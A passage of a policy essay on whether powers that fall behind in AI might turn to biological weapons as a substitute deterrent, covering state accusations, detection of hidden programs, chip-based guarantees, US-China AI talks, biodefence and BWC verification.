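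The accusation against Russia is the most serious. The State Department says that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and use biological weapons for a range of military purposes. The public evidence falls well short of supporting that conclusion. Russia is renovating a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on viruses as weapons. It keeps outsiders away from its military laboratories and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. An offensive program would explain all this, but a secretive government might behave the same way over a defensive one. The State Department says it may have more information that is classified, which readers cannot judge.

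Much of the skill is tacit, so Russia's ability to build such weapons today depends heavily on whether the Soviet program ever stopped. A weapons scientist who was 30 in 1985 is now 71. If the State Department is right that the program continued, scientists of that generation have been training successors for decades. Russia would have to relearn much of the work if it stopped in the 1990s.

Russia rejects the charge. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the State Department's 2021 report lacked "any conclusive evidence", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Independent American analysts had made a similar complaint about the previous year's edition in FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, though they were criticising the report as a whole. Russia also makes its own accusations. In June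 2026 the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported a claim by Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, head of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, that newly published American intelligence documents proved Ukraine had violated the BWC. Cross and Carus regard Russia's earlier claims of this kind as disinformation, and think most of the world has rejected them.

Distrust makes ordinary events hard to interpret. Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that officials gave conflicting accounts after an employee of a Russian plague research institute died. Plague occurs naturally in parts of Russia and has to be studied, so the death is not evidence of a weapons program. But the long cover-up at Sverdlovsk gives outsiders reason to be suspicious of conflicting official accounts.

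North Korea has the weakest science of the three nuclear states. The US State Department says it can do genetic engineering, based partly on statements by North Korea's own State Academy of Sciences, but this ability is now common in university laboratories. In 2017 North Korea said that, as a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, it opposed developing and possessing biological weapons. In September 2026 it warned that closer American and South Korean cooperation on countering such weapons could bring a nuclear response, according to Reddy (2026), in *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*.

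China could build such a weapon more easily than the other two, but it has less reason to because it can afford more missiles and its AI is only months behind. The American accusation against China is also much milder, covering its old program and recent military research on toxins with possible weapons uses. The report adds that China could probably use public AI tools in such work, but the same is true of any country with competent biologists.

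Iran's case shows what a hedge might look like. The State Department says Iran could turn legitimate research to weapons if its leaders asked, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to preserve that option. A lagging state could develop the same capability without clearly breaking the treaty, and wait until a crisis to decide whether to build weapons.

### Finding a hidden program

Intelligence services have both underestimated and overestimated biological weapons programs. According to Cross and Carus, a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to grasp the size of the Soviet program the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell wrongly told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came mainly from one defector, who later admitted to lying.

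Satellites and spies are best at detecting things that have only one purpose, and early work on a biological weapon looks much like work on a vaccine. Historians know a good deal about Taiwan's secret nuclear program of the 1970s and 1980s, but almost nothing about the biological program it may have had at the same time.

A state that leads in AI might get further by looking for people and money. It could use software to compare scientific papers, purchases, job records and intercepted messages in many languages, and to identify specialists who had disappeared from public view. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did something similar unaided in 1942, when he saw that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

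A search like this would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 laboratories that could do relevant work, and five of them are secretly working on weapons. A very good system flags 90 percent of the weapons laboratories and only 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 104 laboratories, of which four or five would be working on weapons. Intelligence agencies would find such a short list very useful, but a state that fired missiles at every site on it would hit about 100 laboratories that had no part in the weapons work. The system would also have a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of the five, assuming that each had an independent chance of escaping notice. A mobile missile launcher is easier to identify, because few other objects look like one in a clear image.

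This difference could draw a lagging power towards biological weapons. China's new missile silos were visible from space, but a weapons laboratory can sit inside a university. Cross and Carus point out that nobody has a good way to measure a biological arsenal, so a rival that found part of one could not be sure how much remained. Leaders who had seen AI find their missile launchers might well think biological weapons were safer because they have no visible launchers.

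Methods that help conceal a weapons program are poorly suited to retaliation, however. A program small enough to escape notice has usually been too small to produce an effective weapon. The large programs mostly avoided keeping big stockpiles and relied on factories that could start production when war approached. That suits an attacker, who chooses the date. A state that has just lost its nuclear forces can't wait for a factory, so it would need finished weapons and trained units, which intelligence services have the best chance of spotting. AI could ease this problem if it allowed a much smaller team to do the work, but the state would still need weapons and crews ready before the attack.

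The threat of detection would also slow an undiscovered program. Its managers would have to keep staff away from phones, foreign colleagues and perhaps each other to avoid detection by an AI that reads everything. Tacit knowledge would then spread even more slowly than it did in the Soviet institutes. If the state announced the weapon to deter its rival, the rival would know that some of the suspects on its list were guilty and would search much harder.

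### Whether the treaty and the stigma would hold

The BWC has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and none has ever withdrawn. A frightened government would be more likely to stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did, than to withdraw and reveal its intentions years before it had a weapon. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. It has stayed in the BWC, although the United States accuses it of violating that treaty too.

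Membership still makes a program more difficult. It gives scientists a reason to refuse the work or report it, foreign companies a reason not to supply it, and other countries grounds for sanctions. But these penalties matter least to two of the three powers most likely to lag, Russia and North Korea, which are already under heavy sanctions. In May 2024 the United States sanctioned several more Russian government bodies and companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons. Further sanctions would hurt China much more because it depends on foreign trade.

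Stigma has not prevented small, deniable uses of poison. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) mentions a report by European governments at the Munich Security Conference that epibatidine, a toxin found in South American dart frogs, killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. Russia denies this. If the governments are right, Russia, a member of both the BWC and the CWC, was willing to use a banned toxin against one man who posed no threat to the country's survival. Threatening a rival's whole population would be a far graver step, and a state would have to do it openly.

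Two governments that feared destruction made different choices about chemical weapons. In the summer of 1940, expecting a German invasion, Britain prepared to use poison gas on enemy troops as they landed, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Some officers objected on moral grounds, but the preparations went ahead. In 1945 Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agent that no other country possessed, but it never used them, even as the regime collapsed. Historians mostly attribute this to fear of retaliation and a mistaken belief that the Allies also had nerve agents. A lagging power would have at least as much retaliation to fear, because its rival would still have nuclear weapons.

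## Measures that would reduce the incentive to substitute

A lagging power turns to another weapon only if all five premises hold, so making any one of them false would prevent the substitution. Outsiders have some influence over four of the premises. They have less influence over the third, which is that leaders treat another weapon as a replacement for the nuclear one, because it depends on how those leaders reason in private.

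### Promising to leave the deterrent alone

The most direct measure is a promise by the leading state not to use AI to take away anyone's ability to retaliate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls this a *sovereignty guarantee*. The leader could go on developing AI and keep most of the benefits, while its rivals would have less reason to attack it in self-defence or to look for another weapon.

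Such a promise is easy to make and break, so rivals would want it tied to something they could check. Missile defence is the easiest to check. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two defended sites, later reduced to one with 100 interceptors. Each side could check compliance by satellite because the radars were enormous and took years to build. The United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk this way in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later.

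A cap on interceptors would let the lagging power plan against a known number of them. Suppose 20 of its 100 launchers survive a first strike and 16 of their missiles work. The 44 interceptors the United States has now, fired four at each missile, could engage 11 of the missiles, so at least five would get through. If only two launchers survived, the cap would hardly help, because 44 interceptors are plenty for two missiles. Limits on missile defence therefore do little for a state that mainly fears its rival will find its launchers.

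Limits on finding launchers and submarines are much harder to verify. Since the Cold War, arms control specialists have suggested ocean sanctuaries in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. A state could patrol its own sanctuary for intruders, but small drones and seabed sensors are easy to hide. Navies also need the same equipment to hunt the attack submarines that threaten their ships. A promise not to hack nuclear command systems would be even harder to verify, because an intruder who is only spying looks much like one preparing to block a launch order.

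Aarne and Petrie also worry about weapons that nobody has thought of yet. A treaty that bans specific weapons, such as space-based interceptors, would not cover an unknown method of disarming a rival. To rule out such methods, inspectors would have to monitor the leader's whole research system.

The leader would be giving up something valuable, and American missile defence also protects the country from North Korea. But if sceptics such as Fearon are right that no president could trust a disarming strike enough to order one, the leader would be giving up an option it would probably never use. Unfortunately, a leader that did believe in the strike would give up more by making the promise, and that is the leader its rivals would most need to restrain.

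### Guarantees built into AI chips

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see what a computer program is for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) illustrates the difference with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent physical test that experts on both sides would accept.

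Aarne and Petrie propose putting each advanced AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which could report what the chip had been used for or stop it from running certain jobs. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *flexHEG*.

A government can stop cooperating at any moment if the second processor only reports. The protection lasts longer if the processor also enforces rules, because the chips would then accept new rules only when all the members, or a large majority, had signed them electronically. A state could still leave by manufacturing unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react. This partly answers the objection that promises can't bind a future president.

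Rivals would have to trust the hardware, which is difficult when one of them may have designed it. One solution is to fit each device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and have it lock if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie also suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, this testing would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With ten doctored devices, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than the theft of a finished model, which might require only one doctored device.

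The larger problem is that chips could not easily enforce rules against particular uses. Aarne and Petrie concede that a chip could hardly detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs. It would also be hard for a chip to distinguish a program that looks for missile launchers in satellite images from one that counts lorries. It is easier to limit quantities, such as the computing power used to train one model.

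Quantity limits are one kind of *balance-of-power guarantee*, Aarne and Petrie's term for measures that stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI generally. Another kind would give each bloc a veto, in its simplest form the ability to switch off many of the other's AI chips. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often, but it would give the lagging power something to bargain with other than sabotage. However, a government that came to depend on AI for its hospitals and army might see a foreign off switch as a worse danger than the one the switch was meant to remove.

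The leader would much prefer the narrow guarantee about nuclear forces, because the broad one would make it give up its lead. The lagging power has reason to insist on the broad one while it still has leverage. If it accepts the narrow guarantee and falls twenty years behind, it will have little left to bargain with when someone invents a new way to disarm it.

The number of parties is more manageable, because only a few states and companies can make advanced chips and their agreement would matter most. They would also have to register the unrestricted chips that already exist, or a government could train models on those. This is all still a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie call parts of it quite speculative.

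### What governments discussed in 2026

American and Chinese officials talked about AI more in 2026 than in the two years before. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) traces these talks to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when he and President Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. The previous dialogue had met in May 2024. According to Laurie Chen of Reuters, the United States wanted the talks to cover monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks.

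At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also announced an AI dialogue that was due to meet by November, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

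The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement also would not reassure a state that feared for its deterrent, because a disarming strike planned with AI and ordered by a human president would comply with it. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons on its own.

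President Putin joined Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a meeting on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes the result as a promise of dialogue, with no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. The three set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

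China has traditionally refused arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts but, more encouragingly, Xi's published statement did not repeat that condition. China still has an obvious reason to resist equal limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each (Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

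There are now two sets of talks, one on AI and one on nuclear weapons. The governments have announced nothing in either that covers the use of AI to find submarines, hack launch systems or build better missile defences. Russia probably has the most to fear from all three uses, but it takes part only in the nuclear talks.

### Helping a rival keep its deterrent

A leading power that won't limit its own forces could still make it easier for the lagging power to protect its forces, most simply by tolerating the steps it takes to do so. If Russia or China sends more submarines to sea or disperses its launchers, the United States could choose not to treat this as a provocation or add interceptors in response. This needs no treaty, and the rival can see whether the United States adds interceptors.

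Active help is rarer and has gone mostly to friendly countries. In the 1970s the United States secretly helped France improve its missiles, partly by telling French engineers whether their approach was right. After 2001 it reportedly spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. American officials also considered sharing the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but Pakistani officials feared that the locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Russia would be at least as suspicious of American hardware.

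A force that is harder to destroy can be dangerous in other ways. Launchers on the road are more exposed to accidents and theft than launchers in a guarded base. Letting submarine captains fire without new orders makes retaliation more certain but also makes an unauthorised launch easier. A government that feels safe from a nuclear attack may take more risks with conventional forces, as Pakistan did when it sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir in 1999, a year after its nuclear tests. South Korea and Japan would object strongly to any policy that made North Korea's arsenal more secure.

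Even with these dangers, a few more missile submarines look much better than a contagious weapon. The leader could reduce the risks by favouring remedies that give the other side more time, such as more submarines at sea, over those that leave it less, such as launch on warning. Sharing warning data would also help. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but it never opened.

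A nuclear umbrella is another way to replace a failing deterrent. Poor Toulabi's data provide tentative evidence that countries with a nuclear-armed ally are less likely to start a biological program. But among the likely lagging powers, only North Korea has stronger nuclear-armed allies, and a Russian or Chinese umbrella would weaken if American AI also threatened that country's forces. No one can verify in advance that an ally will risk its own cities. President Macron's plan to protect other European states through French nuclear "forward deterrence" is partly an attempt to make such a promise more believable, but it helps countries that have no deterrent of their own to lose.

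Shared access to AI would address the gap in AI capability itself. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share access without handing over the model. The lagging power would privately run the leader's model on its own guaranteed chips. It could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not later withdraw access. A state with the same AI as its rival could use it to design better decoys and find flaws in its own command network. The safeguards would have to be good, because a model that can help with those tasks might also be able to help with a biological weapon.

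President Reagan made a similar offer in the 1980s, when he promised to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share its dairy equipment. The United States now restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and tightened those restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. A Chinese leader might respond to an American offer to share the best AI models much as Gorbachev did.

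### Making the weapon less useful

Biodefence has a large practical advantage over the measures discussed so far, because the leading power can do it without anyone's permission. Vaccines, early detection and air filtration in buildings would also save lives in natural epidemics. If a lagging power concluded that a biological weapon could no longer hurt its rival enough to deter it, the fourth premise would fail.

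*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, Harvard, 2026) divides the work into prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Attribution, or identifying who was responsible for an attack, matters less here than usual because it discourages states that hope to attack in secret, and a state trying to deter wants everyone to know the weapon is its own.

*Deterrence by denial* means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that defences against biological weapons are generally weak, and that a government that publicly relies on them while they are weak may persuade others that such weapons are worth having. She would put more effort into showing how much biological weapons programs cost and how little they achieve. Curran and Eyal's argument that pandemic weapons are worthless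 could serve the same purpose.

Persuasion takes few resources, but its success depends on who does it. A lagging power would notice that its rival had strong reasons to call the weapon useless. If Tucker is right, Nixon renounced biological weapons partly to create the impression that they were useless. The argument might be more convincing coming from the lagging power's own scientists, or from neutral countries that would suffer from a pandemic as much as anyone.

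A large biodefence program can also frighten the rival it is meant to discourage. Vaccine developers may need to study the disease in ways that would also help build a weapon, and a state that had vaccinated its population would be safer if it started an epidemic itself. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet to study how it worked. American officials called the project defensive, but the United States had left it out of its annual declarations under the BWC.

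AI makes this suspicion worse. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nathan Paxton argues that distrust in one part of a rivalry spreads to others. If the United States tries to keep a lead in AI and lock China out, Chinese leaders may grow more suspicious of what the United States intends to do with biology. China might then want biological weapons to deter American ones, even if it still trusted its nuclear forces completely.

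The usual remedy is for the leader to be more open, by publishing its defensive research, inviting foreign scientists to work in its laboratories and sharing its vaccines widely, including with the lagging power. Sharing vaccines with a rival would be hard to explain to voters, but a vaccine that protects both populations from a pathogen makes that pathogen less useful as a weapon to both governments. The leader would still want to keep some details secret, because a complete account of its defences would help anyone trying to get past them.

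### Verifying the ban on biological weapons

Better verification would weaken the fifth premise by making a program harder to hide. Even imperfect verification could help. If a program takes five years and has an independent 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, the chance of discovery before it finishes is about 41 percent. If verification raised the annual chance to 25 percent, the total would rise to about 76 percent. A government that expected discovery long before it had a usable weapon would have much less reason to start.

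Members of the BWC spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The current talks are more modest. A working group has spent four years on recommendations for the treaty's 2027 review conference. They cover seven areas, one of which is compliance and verification.

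NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that only five days of negotiation remained after the group's ninth session in August 2026. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science, including when it should report, but remained deeply divided over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. Because the members work by consensus, any government, including one with much to hide, can block a result that nearly all the others want.

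Tristan Volpe, also writing in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, gives a deeper reason for the slow progress. Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, or when it has few civilian uses. Biotechnology meets neither condition, which puts it in what he calls a "dead zone" for verifiable cooperation. Useful inspections would have to intrude on thousands of ordinary companies and universities. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in earlier proposals.

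In September 2025 Trump surprised specialists by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the treaty's members to focus less on the proposal's details and more on using the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* gave a less favorable assessment, contrasting the speech with more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

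AI could help inspectors much as it would help intelligence services, and could also be used to scan disease reports for unusual outbreaks. But DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a cheating state could use AI to learn what a monitoring system detects and avoid it. A state could also feed the system false health data to hide an accident or frame a rival. Many governments would suspect that a system built by the United States was meant to spy on them.

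A system that everyone could trust would therefore need several owners. International staff could run it on data that members had agreed to provide. They could also publish its methods and let different countries test it. Even then, its output should lead to questions and visits before any accusation. It would be most useful for choosing which laboratories human inspectors should visit, but the BWC has no inspectors.

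### The case for pressing the advantage

Many American officials would reject much of this. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI models. He was talking about cyberattacks, but the same view extends naturally to nuclear weapons, where it implies that the United States should pursue a decisive advantage and respond to any attempt at substitution with threats or force.

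There is a good case against unilateral restraint, because it would not restrain other countries and the United States might fall behind. Lewis doubts that China or Russia wants serious talks on AI's risks, and warns that China might enter negotiations mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

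Mutual vulnerability is also dangerous because it depends on every nuclear government avoiding a catastrophic mistake for as long as the weapons exist. A defence that worked would save millions of lives if one government made such a mistake. By comparison, substitution is speculative. No nuclear state is known to have done it, biological weapons are hard to build, and the leader would have better tools than anyone for finding a secret program. Concessions might even encourage what they were meant to prevent. If Russia won limits on American missile defence because it might otherwise build a plague weapon, other governments would learn that they could win concessions by hinting at similar weapons.

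That last argument is serious, and it favours offering assurances early and for general reasons, before anyone has made a threat. The other arguments are weaker once a threat has been made. A threat works only if the other side expects to be safe if it complies. A leader that said "build this weapon and we will attack" while also acquiring the means to disarm its rival would give that rival very little reason to comply. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical programs in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him eight years later. North Korean officials have often cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

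Preventive attacks also have problems. Israel's attack on Osirak made Iraq work harder on a nuclear weapon and hide the work better. Unlike Iraq, a lagging power could retaliate with nuclear missiles, at least at first. The leader would most want to stop a biological program in its early years, but attacking the laboratories then could start a nuclear war because the rival's nuclear deterrent would still work. By the time the leader could attack safely, the biological weapon might be ready.
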